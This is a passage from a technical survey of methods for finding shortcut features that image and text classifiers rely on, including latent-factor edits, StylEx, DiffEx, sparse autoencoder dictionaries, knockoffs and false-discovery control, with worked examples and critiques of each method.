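The penalty for using a factor is therefore larger when the factor correlates strongly with the label. For a neural network, the penalty is approximately the same when the noise is small, with the slope of the network's output along factor $j$ in place of $w_j$. Predicting the label from the noisy code adds another penalty on these slopes and on how sharply they change.

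Adding equal noise to every factor did not help on Colored MNIST, which suggests that targeting the noise matters. The noise also did not help when Pal and colleagues removed the loss that keeps the two outputs close.

### When the core feature has the higher correlation

The assumption behind SITAR holds on Colored MNIST because of the dataset's design. If two equally common classes have labels of +1 and −1, a property that agrees with the label with probability $q$ has a correlation of $2q-1$ with it. This gives 0.8 for colour, which agrees 90% of the time, but only 0.5 for shape, because a quarter of the labels are wrong.

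If the labels had fewer errors, the order would reverse. The next table assumes that colour still agrees with the final label 90% of the time and that one factor represents each property exactly.

| Label errors | Correlation of shape | Correlation of colour | Stronger penalty on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.8 | Colour |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 | Neither |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.8 | Shape |
| None | 1.0 | 0.8 | Shape |

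Most datasets for real tasks are meant to have label error rates far below 25%. In Waterbirds, no background factor could correlate more strongly with the label than a factor that represented bird type perfectly. In the full CelebA training set, the correlation between gender and blond hair is only 0.31.

Even so, Pal and colleagues found that the highest-scoring factor in their CelebA model changed a person's apparent gender and left hair colour largely unchanged. One reason may be that the autoencoder spread hair colour over several factors, each with a lower correlation. A digit's shape probably also needs several factors. Spreading a signal equally over four independent factors reduces its total penalty to a quarter. SITAR could then penalise colour more than shape even with 5% label errors, but only because the autoencoder needed more factors for shape. A spurious attribute spread over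 many factors, such as a varied background, would also receive a smaller penalty.

Pal and colleagues respond to the worry about penalising useful features by pointing out that SITAR only makes the classifier less sensitive to a factor, so the classifier can still use the factor if it helps enough. They tested this on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour was unrelated to the label, so the only useful factors were core ones. SITAR's accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 74.4% for standard training, a modest loss that supports their response.

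But colour was useless in that test, so the classifier had no shortcut to use. The risk is greater when a dataset contains a core feature and a slightly weaker shortcut, because penalising the core feature favours the shortcut. The table shows this effect in the weights of a linear classifier with one factor for shape and one for colour, trained with squared error, with $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=4$ for SITAR.

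| Label errors | Training | Weight of shape | Weight of colour | Follows when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Standard | 0.21 | 0.71 | Colour |
| 25% | SITAR | 0.19 | 0.17 | Shape |
| 5% | Standard | 0.67 | 0.32 | Shape |
| 5% | SITAR | 0.155 | 0.164 | Colour |

When 25% of labels are wrong, SITAR corrects a classifier that would have relied on colour, but when 5% are wrong, the same settings make a classifier that relied on shape rely on colour instead. Real networks have more factors and train the encoder at the same time, so this reversal might not occur in them. Pal and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST do not test this case, because they varied how often colour agreed with the label but kept the label errors at 25%.

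## Finding the factors that change a classifier's output

Scores that link a latent factor to the label are computed without the classifier, so they would be the same for every network trained on the dataset. To test a particular classifier, an auditor changes one factor in an image's latent code, decodes the result into a new image and records how the classifier's output changes.

### Measuring the effect of one factor

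Let $g$ be the decoder and $f$ the classifier's probability for one class. For image $i$ with posterior means $\mu_i$, the effect of raising factor $j$ by $\delta$ is

$$\Delta_{ij}=f\big(g(\mu_i+\delta\,\mathbf u_j)\big)-f\big(g(\mu_i)\big),$$

where $\mathbf u_j$ is 1 for factor $j$ and 0 for every other factor. The average of $\Delta_{ij}$ over many images is the factor's effect on the classifier.

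The second term uses the reconstructed image instead of the original photograph because decoding alone can change the classifier's output. If the classifier gives a photograph 0.80 and its blurry reconstruction 0.60, comparing edited images with the photograph would wrongly attribute the 0.20 drop to the factor.

The table shows a hypothetical classifier's probability of "water bird" for four images, before and after changes to two factors.

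| Image | Before | Background changed | Effect | Brightness changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | +0.60 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.50 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.25 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.80 | +0.35 | 0.45 | 0 |

Changing the background raises the probability by 0.35 on average and flips the predicted class of two images. Brightness has an average effect of zero because its effects on different images cancel out. Its average absolute effect is 0.25, so the classifier does respond to brightness. An auditor should therefore compute both averages.

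Changes in probability also understate effects near 0 and 1. The new background raises image 3's probability by only 0.05, from 0.90 to 0.95, but more than doubles its odds, from 9 to 19. Measuring the change in log odds avoids this problem.

### What else an edit can change

When a classifier's output changes on edited images, the intended property may not be the cause, because the edit may have changed something else as well.

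Suppose bird type and background each run from −1 (land) to +1 (water), and a classifier uses only bird type. Its log odds of "water bird" rise by 3 for each unit of bird type. If an edit moves the background from −1 to +1 but also moves bird type by 0.2, the log odds rise by 0.6, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The auditor would attribute this change to the background, which the classifier ignores. This mistake is especially likely with mixed factors.

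For Waterbirds, an auditor could paste the original bird back into the edited image. If the effect on the classifier's output disappears, the edit's changes to the bird caused it. This check would not work for gender in face images, because gender isn't confined to a region that can be cut out and pasted back.

An edit can also produce an image unlike any real one, and a classifier's output on such an image is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can change a classifier's output, and a generator rewarded in training for changing the output might learn to make them.

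An auditor can reduce these risks by keeping each factor within the range found in real images. Random edits that change the pixels by the same amount provide a baseline, much as random patches did in the X-ray study. The auditor can also test the edits on a second classifier trained from different starting weights, since a pattern that depends on quirks of the first network is less likely to affect the second.

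### Learning factors that inform the output

A generative model trained without the classifier may use several factors to represent a single property that affects the classifier's output. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) instead train a VAE to gather such properties into a few factors, keeping the classifier fixed.

They divide the latent code into $z_R$, which should affect the classifier's output, and $z_N$, which should only help describe the images. Training looks for the decoder that maximises

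$$I(z_R;\hat y)+\lambda\,D\big(p(g(z_R,z_N)),\,p(x)\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $D$ measures how well the generated images match the data. For $D$ they use the ordinary VAE objective. The constant $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The first term is the mutual information between $z_R$ and the classifier's prediction. Suppose $z_R$ has two equally likely values, and the average probability of class 1 is 0.9 at one and 0.1 at the other. The mutual information is then 0.37 nats, out of a possible 0.69. It would be zero if the average probability were 0.5 at both.

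In the experiment with handwritten digits, each training step draws 100 values of $z_R$ and combines each with 25 random values of $z_N$. The decoder turns the 2,500 codes into images, the classifier scores them, and the program averages the scores for each value of $z_R$. Training also needs the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the image, which an auditor may not have for a commercial classifier.

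**Why mutual information counts as causal influence here.** Mutual information normally measures only association. In the COVID-19 collection, chest position gives information about the lungs because both depend on the source of the X-ray. So observing a low chest is different from moving a chest down in an image.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues start from a measure called information flow, which replaces observed probabilities with the probabilities that result from setting a variable. In their model, nothing causes $z_R$, and it is independent of $z_N$. Setting it therefore gives the same distribution of predictions as observing it:

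$$p(\hat y\mid do(z_R))=p(\hat y\mid z_R).$$

Information flow then equals mutual information. This holds for images drawn from the model, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note that the causal interpretation depends on their modelling assumptions.

Averaging over $z_N$ can still hide an effect. If raising $z_R$ changes the output from 0.1 to 0.9 for half the images and from 0.9 to 0.1 for the others, the average output is 0.5 at both values of $z_R$ and the mutual information is zero. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also analyse a version that holds $z_N$ fixed, $I(z_R;\hat y\mid z_N)$, which would be 0.37 nats here.

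**Choosing the number of factors.** The model is first trained with only $z_N$, and factors are added until more of them no longer improve the fit to the data. Factors are then converted to $z_R$ one at a time until the mutual information stops rising, with $\lambda$ adjusted at each step to preserve the fit.

The weight $\lambda$ also affects what the factors mean. In a simple two-dimensional example, the classifier assigns class 1 only if two conditions hold. With a small $\lambda$, both factors in $z_R$ point in nearly the same direction, the one that satisfies both conditions at once, so two factors that affect the output do not necessarily correspond to two properties that the classifier checks. A larger $\lambda$ makes their directions differ more.

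The first experiment used a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. The method used one factor for $z_R$ and seven for $z_N$. Varying $z_R$ opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits and changed the prediction. The other factors altered slant and thickness without changing the prediction. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared the resulting images with heatmaps from four other methods, using one example of each digit. The heatmaps could not separate the loops from slant or thickness, which involve the same pixels.

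The second classifier sorted T-shirts, dresses and coats from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with 95.2% accuracy. When one factor was replaced with a random draw from the prior for each validation image, accuracy fell considerably for the two factors in $z_R$ and hardly at all for the four in $z_N$. Accuracy was also reported for unedited reconstructions, so the effect of an edit can be separated from that of decoding.

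These experiments show that the method can separate what a classifier uses from what it ignores. Neither dataset had a planted shortcut, so the experiments don't show whether the method can tell a shortcut from a core feature.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue that an explanation should use only combinations of properties that occur naturally in the data, and their method encourages this through the term $D$. This would make it harder to separate the effects of bird and background, because testing whether a classifier relies on background requires water birds on land, which are rare in Waterbirds. The VAE may also mix bird and background in $z_R$ because they are correlated, and the auditor then could not tell their effects apart.

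### Optimising a direction in the latent space

In *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, Li and Xu (2021) use a trained generator without modifying it. They search its latent space for a direction that changes the classifier's predictions but does not represent the property the classifier is supposed to predict, which they call the target.

Earlier work found that a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the latent space, can separate the codes of young faces from those of old ones. Moving a code at a right angle to this boundary changes the face's age. Li and Xu represent an unknown attribute by such a hyperplane, with a normal vector $w$ for its direction and an offset $o$ for its position. The attribute therefore doesn't have to match a single latent factor.

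Their program repeats four steps:

1. It draws a random code and moves it to the nearest point $z'$ on the hyperplane.
2. It generates $N$ images from codes at steps $t_1,\dots,t_N$ along $w$, on both sides of $z'$.
3. It runs the classifier on each image.
4. It adjusts $w$ and $o$ to make the predictions vary more from one image to the next.

Writing $I_i=G\big(z'+t_i\,w/\|w\|\big)$ for the $i$-th image from generator $G$, the total variation loss is

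$$\mathcal L_V=-\log\frac1{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\big|f(I_{i+1})-f(I_i)\big|.$$

Predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 change by 0.2 at each step, which gives a loss of $-\ln 0.2=1.61$. Predictions of 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 give a lower loss of 1.32, even though the first and last are equal. The loss can therefore detect a classifier that responds to both extremes, such as very dark and very bright images.

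**Keeping the target out.** On its own, this loss would often lead back to the target, because turning a man into a woman changes a gender classifier's output more than almost anything else does. Li and Xu therefore use labels to find the target's direction $w_t$ and those of any attributes $k$ the auditor already knows about. They add the penalty

$$\mathcal L_\perp=w^\top w_t+\sum_k w^\top w_k$$

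with a weight of 10 or 100, depending on the dataset. They intend this to keep $w$ at right angles to the other directions. As printed, though, the penalty is lowest when the vectors point in opposite directions, and the opposite of the target's direction is still the target, traversed in reverse. A square or an absolute value would avoid this. The directions they found were close to right angles with the target, so their program may use one.

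Li and Xu tested 480 settings on two datasets with known attributes, dSprites and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). For each setting, they trained a classifier on data where a chosen attribute matched the target 90% of the time. They then compared the direction they found with the true directions of that attribute and the target, using the absolute cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means the two directions lie on the same line, and 0 means they are at right angles.

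They compared their method with two others. One takes the single VAE factor with the largest effect on the classifier, after excluding the factor most similar to the target. The other does the same with directions from the Hessian Penalty, a method for separating properties in a generator without using a classifier. In the table, better results have a higher cosine with the chosen attribute and a lower cosine with the target. The last row is the average for a random direction in 10 dimensions, the size of these models' latent codes.

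| Method | SmallNORB: attribute | SmallNORB: target | dSprites: attribute | dSprites: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single VAE factor | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Hessian Penalty | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Li and Xu | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Random direction | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Li and Xu rank the methods by the difference between the two cosines, and their method has the best average on both datasets. This advantage comes from its low cosine with the target, since its directions were no closer to the chosen attribute than random ones would be. Without the penalty, the cosine with the target rises to 0.27 on SmallNORB, so the penalty does reduce it.

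The directions also changed the classifier's output too much. On SmallNORB, the average change per step was 0.13, compared with 0.06 along the chosen attribute's true direction. Li and Xu attribute the excess to directions that change the target along with the chosen attribute. In this test at least, looking for the largest change in output was a poor way to isolate one attribute.

The generators in this test were trained on balanced data, but an auditor may have only skewed data. Li and Xu therefore repeated the SmallNORB test with generators trained on the classifier's own skewed distribution. The cosines were 0.24 with the attribute and 0.13 with the target. The penalty still worked, but the directions were again no closer to the chosen attribute than expected by chance.

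Nobody knew the true attribute for gender classifiers trained on CelebA and on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. Li and Xu therefore measured the effects of age, smiling, glasses and head pose, and treated the attribute with the largest effect as the answer. For four pairs of classifier and generator, the directions they found had cosines of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.28 with that attribute's direction. These generators have 512-dimensional codes, where 95% of random directions have a cosine below 0.09, so only the last result is clearly better than chance.

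The traversals are more persuasive than the cosines. When Li and Xu excluded all four known attributes, the images changed in lighting and in baldness or hair length. They also studied object and scene classifiers, using generators trained on a single class. A generator trained only on cats can't turn a cat into a dog, so the target stays fixed without a penalty. The cat classifier responded to the shade of the fur, the tower classifier to whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower, and the bedroom classifier to the number of beds, though beds are arguably a core feature of a bedroom.

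Ten people named the most obvious change in each traversal without knowing which method had produced it. In one of the four face settings, 68% of the answers for Li and Xu's method were baldness or hair length. In another, the most common answer was age, which their penalty should have excluded. For cats, towers, conference rooms and bedrooms, people agreed on one answer more often with Li and Xu's method than with the Hessian Penalty.

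This study tests whether people can describe the traversals, but the change people notice most may not be the one that affects the classifier. Li and Xu acknowledge that one of their directions mixed lighting with beards. The beard could easily be what changes a gender classifier's output, even if most viewers mentioned the lighting.

### Searching the style coordinates of a generator

*Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, which combines a generator trained for one classifier with a search for the factors that change that classifier's output. The generator is based on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. StyleGAN2 controls each layer of the generator with a list of numbers called style coordinates, and adjusting a single coordinate often changes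 just one visible property.

An ordinary GAN can omit details that affect a classifier's output. When the StylEx team trained one on retinal photographs without using the classifier, the classifier classified all the generated images as healthy, so editing them could not reveal which signs of disease the classifier used.

StylEx adds an encoder, so it can edit real photographs, and gives the generator the classifier's output $C(x)$ for the original image. The training loss is

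$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}+\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big].$$

The first two terms come from ordinary StyleGAN2 training. The third term keeps the reconstruction $x'$ close to the original image $x$ and their codes close to each other. The last term penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images, so the generator has to preserve whatever the classifier responds to.

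A procedure called AttFind searches for coordinates that, when changed, raise the classifier's output for a class $y$. It starts with images that the classifier assigns to other classes.

1. For every image and every coordinate, raise and lower the coordinate by a fixed amount, generate both images, and record the change in the classifier's raw score for $y$.
2. Average the changes over the images, separately for each coordinate and direction.
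3. Discard any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions.
4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
5. Remove the images whose score rose by more than a threshold $t$, and repeat until no images remain or the search has found enough coordinates.

Step 5 helps the search find different properties. If two coordinates both add glasses, selecting the first removes the images on which glasses have a large effect, so the second has little effect on the images that remain. A property that matters for only a few images can then rise in the ranking.

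Step 3 can discard a factor that the classifier uses. Suppose images of one class all have medium exposure, while those of the other are often very dark or very bright. A classifier could use this difference, and making a medium image either darker or brighter would then raise its score for the second class. AttFind would discard exposure because both changes raise the score, whereas Li and Xu's loss could detect it.

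The search also requires many images. Testing 32 factors in both directions on 1,000 photographs takes 64,000 edits in the first round, and this count grows in proportion to the number of coordinates.

**Association and effect give different rankings.** The StylEx paper tested classifiers of faces, animals, leaves and retinal photographs, all with at least 95% accuracy. For six of these classifiers, it measured how many of 1,000 images could be made to switch to another class by changing up to ten coordinates. It compared StylEx with an earlier method that ranks the coordinates of a standard StyleGAN2 by how much their values differ between labels, which is a measure of association, like label correlation.

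| Classifier | Ranked by difference between labels | AttFind, standard training | AttFind, StylEx training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy or diseased retinas | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

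The first two columns both use generators trained without the classifier, so the columns differ mainly in how the coordinates were chosen. For perceived gender, the coordinates most associated with the label flipped the classifier's prediction for 14.3% of the images, while those chosen for their effect on the classifier flipped it for 82.7%. This is strong evidence that ranking coordinates by association can miss what a classifier relies on.

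Training the generator with the classifier made little difference for faces but a large one for leaves and retinas, where the classes differ in small details. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates flipped the classifier's output for only a quarter of the images, and it took 40 to flip it for 94%.

In a user study, people saw two animations of the same coordinate and then chose which of two others matched them. They were right 92% to 98% of the time for StylEx and 65% to 91% for the ranking by labels, compared with 50% for guessing. This result alone is little evidence that they understood the factors, because Ross and colleagues found that people can match pictures by eye without understanding what a factor means.

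The second part is better evidence. Other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words, and for every StylEx coordinate but one, their descriptions all shared at least one word. For the coordinate with the most effect on perceived age, everyone mentioned glasses.

Even when viewers agree on what a coordinate changes, it may also make changes they cannot see. The generator receives the classifier's output during training, and its loss depends on that output. A coordinate could add glasses and a faint pattern that affects the classifier more than the glasses do, and the flip rates would be just as high. Photographing the same people with and without glasses would test the classifier without using the generator.

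The StylEx paper warns that an edited image shows how the classifier's output changes, not how the true label would. If adding glasses changes a classifier's output to "old", the change may reflect a bias in the classifier rather than a reliable sign of age.

### Medical images and an expert panel

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to eight tasks with photographs of the retina, photographs of the outer eye, and chest X-rays. They ranked coordinates by the share of images whose predicted probability changed by more than 0.15 when they edited the coordinate. To remove edits that took images outside the normal range, they excluded coordinates that moved the prediction in opposite directions.

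A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers then studied the edited images, described each change and proposed reasons why it might help the classifier. Some changes served as a check on the method because doctors already knew them. For example, spokes in the lens of the eye raised the predicted probability of a cataract, and a larger heart raised the predicted probability of an abnormal X-ray.

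Other changes looked spurious. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and changing the eyeliner coordinate also changed a separate prediction of the person's sex. The panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up to predict anaemia.

The result does not show whether the classifier uses eyeliner itself. An edit that adds eyeliner might also change the lashes or the skin around the eye, and any of these changes could have altered the predicted sex. Photographs of the same eyes before and after someone applies make-up could settle the question.

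Exposure affected the abnormal X-ray classifier's predictions. The panel suggested that sicker patients more often have X-rays taken at their bedside with portable machines, whose exposure varies more. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. Its results attribute the higher predictions to overexposed, darker images, but its abstract attributes them to underexposure.

Experts can also propose a plausible explanation that turns out to be wrong. In a classifier that predicted race from X-rays, a higher collarbone lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. Collarbones appear higher in bedside X-rays, which the panel expected to be more common among Black patients because they are hospitalised more often. In that case, a higher collarbone would have raised the predicted probability. The panel then noted that White patients made up a relatively high share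 of the bedside X-rays in the training data, but said the question needed more investigation.

Lang and colleagues treat all these explanations as hypotheses and say that their method does not establish causes in patients. The experts could sometimes see a change but not describe it clearly. Large edits sometimes produced unrealistic images. The method also needs a lot of data and computing power, and works best on standardised images. Photographs of skin conditions, taken from different distances and in different light, would be much harder to model.

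### DiffEx and diffusion models

*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Diffusion models are usually more stable to train and produce more varied images, but they have no ready-made list of factors to edit. DiffEx therefore trains an encoder whose code, together with the classifier's output, guides the removal of noise. As in StylEx, the loss penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original image and its reconstruction.

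DiffEx then learns a set of directions in this code. A small network calculates each direction separately for every image, so "shorter hair" can be a different vector in each one. Training makes the effects of one direction similar across images and the effects of different directions dissimilar. It doesn't use the classifier's response to the edits. After training, a search similar to AttFind selects the directions that change the classifier's output most.

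On FFHQ, shorter hair moved a gender classifier's output towards "male", and lipstick moved it towards "female". Several of the ten directions that Bourou and colleagues trained changed the face without affecting the output, so the last step is necessary.

Bourou and colleagues also tested two classifiers that distinguish treated from untreated cells in microscope images. In one dataset, a drug kills breast cancer cells. The directions that moved images towards "treated" removed most of the cell material around the nuclei, removed nuclei, or drew nuclei closer together. In the other, a drug scatters the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside the cell, and all the directions showed this scattering. Measurements of real images confirmed the scattering, so it is not an artifact of the generator. The changes in both datasets are real effects of the drugs, which makes them core features rather than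 shortcuts.

As a check on the reconstructions, the classifiers were run on them and reached accuracies of 100% for the breast cancer cells, 99.5% for faces and 95% for the Golgi images. The paper presents this as evidence that the images contain no hidden patterns that alter the classifier's decisions. But training rewarded reconstructions that kept the classifier's output the same, so high accuracy would be expected with or without such patterns. The test also doesn't show whether images with edited codes contain them.

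Bourou and colleagues compared DiffEx with Global Counterfactual Directions (GCD), a diffusion method that finds its directions from a single image. They measured the edited images by kernel inception distance (KID), which is lower when a set of images is closer to real ones, and structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 when an edited image is identical to the original.

| Dataset | GCD: KID | GCD: SSIM | DiffEx: KID | DiffEx: SSIM |
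|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Breast cancer cells | None found | None found | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Golgi apparatus | None found | None found | 0.032 | 0.69 |

On faces, DiffEx changed less of the image than GCD and produced slightly more realistic results. In the examples shown, DiffEx mainly shortened the hair, while GCD altered several properties at once, which made its edits harder to interpret. But GCD changed the classifier's output more, so an auditor who ranked the two methods by effect alone would have preferred it.

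## Screening thousands of features and verifying each one

The autoencoders in the earlier sections learn between 10 and 512 factors, usually from the dataset under audit. An auditor can instead use a dictionary from a large pretrained network. The dictionary can have thousands of atoms, so it may include narrow properties that a small autoencoder has too few factors to represent. But nobody can view thousands of traversals, and with so many atoms, some will correlate with the label by chance. So the auditor needs a quick way to shortlist atoms and a stricter way to check the ones that remain.

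### Sparse autoencoders as a source of factors

A sparse autoencoder's code is longer than the list of activations it describes, but most of its numbers are zero for any one input. Training minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_k|c_k|\Big],\qquad \hat a=\bar a+\sum_k c_k v_k,$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, $v_k$ is atom $k$, $c_k$ is the coefficient that the encoder gives this atom, and $\bar a$ is a constant. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active atoms.

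The penalty favours atoms that point along frequent patterns. Suppose the activations often shift by 5 units in a particular direction. One atom of length 1 in that direction needs a coefficient of 5. Two atoms of length 1 at right angles to each other, each 45 degrees from that direction, need coefficients of 3.54 each, or 7.07 in total, so they incur a larger penalty. Using one atom for two properties that usually occur together reduces the penalty in the same way, which is one reason sparse autoencoders can also mix correlated properties.

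CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned images, represents an image as 768 numbers, and a public dictionary for it has 6,144 atoms. A public dictionary for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, has 32,768 atoms. An auditor can reuse such a dictionary for many classifiers, and it does not depend on the audited dataset's labels. But it contains only properties that the pretrained network represents, and its decoder produces activations instead of images.

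### Shortlisting atoms by association

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, shortlist atoms from dictionaries with up to 131,000 entries. One of their datasets contains public comments at city council meetings in California, with labels for civil and uncivil remarks. They want to find properties of the text that go with civility so that researchers can vary them in experiments. After discarding noisy atoms, they proceed in three steps:

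1. They standardise each atom's coefficients and compute the absolute difference between the two class means. They keep the atoms with the largest differences, trying shortlists of 16 to 256.
2. They fit a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the shortlist. Cross-validation determines the strength of the penalty.
3. They rank the atoms by persistence, which is an atom's median position across the different regression fits.

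When the two classes are equally common, the standardised difference in step 1 is twice the label correlation, so it has the same weaknesses, including low scores for rare atoms. Suppose one atom is active in 1% of one class and never in the other, while a second is active in 60% of one class and 50% of the other. If active atoms always have the same value, the standardised differences are 0.14 and 0.20. The common atom ranks higher even though its activity is only weak evidence of the class, while the rare atom identifies the class whenever it is active.

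Step 3 addresses the instability of lasso weights, which depend on how many other atoms are in the fit. An auditor could produce a range of fits by varying the penalty. If an atom takes positions 1, 2, 30, 38 and 45 in five fits, its median position is 30. Another atom that takes positions 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 has a median of 4 and ranks higher, although it never comes first.

Feldman and colleagues then read a description of each high-ranking atom and choose by hand the ones whose meaning fits their question. They treat the result as a list of hypotheses.

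### How many irrelevant atoms pass a test

Suppose an auditor tests 6,000 atoms that have nothing to do with the label, at the usual 5% significance level. On average, $6{,}000\times0.05=300$ of them will pass. If the dictionary also contains 100 atoms with a real association and all of them pass, three quarters of the 400 selected atoms are false discoveries.

Collecting more images makes the correlations of the 300 false positives smaller but does not reduce their number, because 5% of irrelevant atoms pass the test at any sample size. The largest of 6,000 independent chance correlations is typically about 0.33 with 128 images and 0.07 with 2,600. In the larger sample, a label correlation of 0.5 is clearly not due to chance, but one of 0.06 could easily be.

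The strictest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. Each atom then needs a p-value below $0.05/6{,}000$, or about 0.000008, which leaves at most a 5% chance of any false discovery. Many weak but real associations would miss this threshold.

A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected atoms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

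$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the rate the auditor will accept. It selects the first $k$ atoms. With $m=6{,}000$ and $q=0.1$, an auditor can select 100 atoms if the hundredth p-value is at most 0.0017. About ten irrelevant atoms would fall below that value by chance, which is a tenth of the selection. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of dependence, but the atoms of a dictionary can be correlated in complicated ways.

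### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a procedure that takes these correlations into account. For each atom, a program generates a knockoff, a synthetic column of coefficients that has the same correlations with the other atoms as the original does. The program does not use the labels, so a knockoff can predict them only through its correlation with the real atoms. Enkhbayar applied the procedure to the Pythia-70M dictionary and 4,096 sentences from film reviews in SST-2, a collection with labels for positive and negative sentiment:

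1. Keep the 512 atoms with the highest average activation, because the method needs more sentences than atoms.
2. Generate a knockoff for each atom.
3. Fit one lasso logistic regression to all 1,024 columns, and compute $W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$, the weight of each atom minus the weight of its knockoff, ignoring signs.
4. Select every atom with $W_j\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies
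$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\max\big(1,\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}\big)}\le q.$$

The regression is as likely to favor an irrelevant atom's knockoff as the atom itself, so $W_j$ for an irrelevant atom is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of atoms below $-t$ therefore indicates how many irrelevant atoms lie above $t$. With $q=0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and the procedure selected 129 atoms. At most 11 atoms can have scored −0.158 or lower, since $(1+11)/129=0.093$ and a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

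Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 atoms carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% do not. The procedure supports only the first part of this claim, because it limits false discoveries but not missed ones. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive, whereas we would expect no more than about 256 if every atom were irrelevant. So some of the 203 atoms with positive statistics below the threshold probably carry information too.

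The guarantee also requires knockoffs that follow the same distribution as the real coefficients. Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution, but a sparse autoencoder sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the 10% rate is an approximation. For example, the atom with the third-highest statistic was active in only 5% of the sentences. Keeping only the most active atoms also removes the other 32,256 before any test, including any that respond to a rare tag or phrase.

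This method can also miss shortcuts. In the standard theory of knockoffs, an atom counts as irrelevant if it adds no information about the label beyond what the other atoms provide. If some atoms recorded bird type perfectly in Waterbirds, the background would add nothing, and the procedure would treat it as irrelevant even if a classifier relied on it heavily. An auditor could avoid this by replacing the label with the classifier's output. Enkhbayar acknowledges that selection shows a statistical association and does not establish causal importance.

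### When a replicated association does not affect the classifier

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, measured how often association and reliance come apart in text classifiers. Their features are not latent factors. Each is a short written test that returns true or false for a text, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without labels, proposes surface patterns, and writes a test for each one.
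2. Language models check and repair the tests, and a program merges patterns that are nearly the same.
3. Fisher's exact test compares how often a pattern occurs with each label. A pattern must pass with Benjamini–Hochberg control and then pass again on data held back for replication.
4. A comparison of the classifier's predictions checks whether it chooses the associated label more often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong.
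5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning. The written test confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning.

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a classifier relies on a feature if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 0.03 on average and the drop is statistically significant. They applied the procedure to MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They found, among other patterns, that sharing many words is associated with implication and that negation in the second sentence is associated with contradiction. They also tested two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb. BERT and RoBERTa are widely used language networks, and RoBERTa was pretrained more thoroughly.

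| Dataset and classifier | Features that passed the association tests | Tested for reliance | Relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| SST-2, BERT | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| IMDb, BERT | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The BERT and RoBERTa classifiers both learned from MNLI, but BERT relied on three contradiction patterns that had almost no effect on RoBERTa. This held for all three random seeds. Another pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplies the odds of contradiction by about 10, but neither classifier relied on it.

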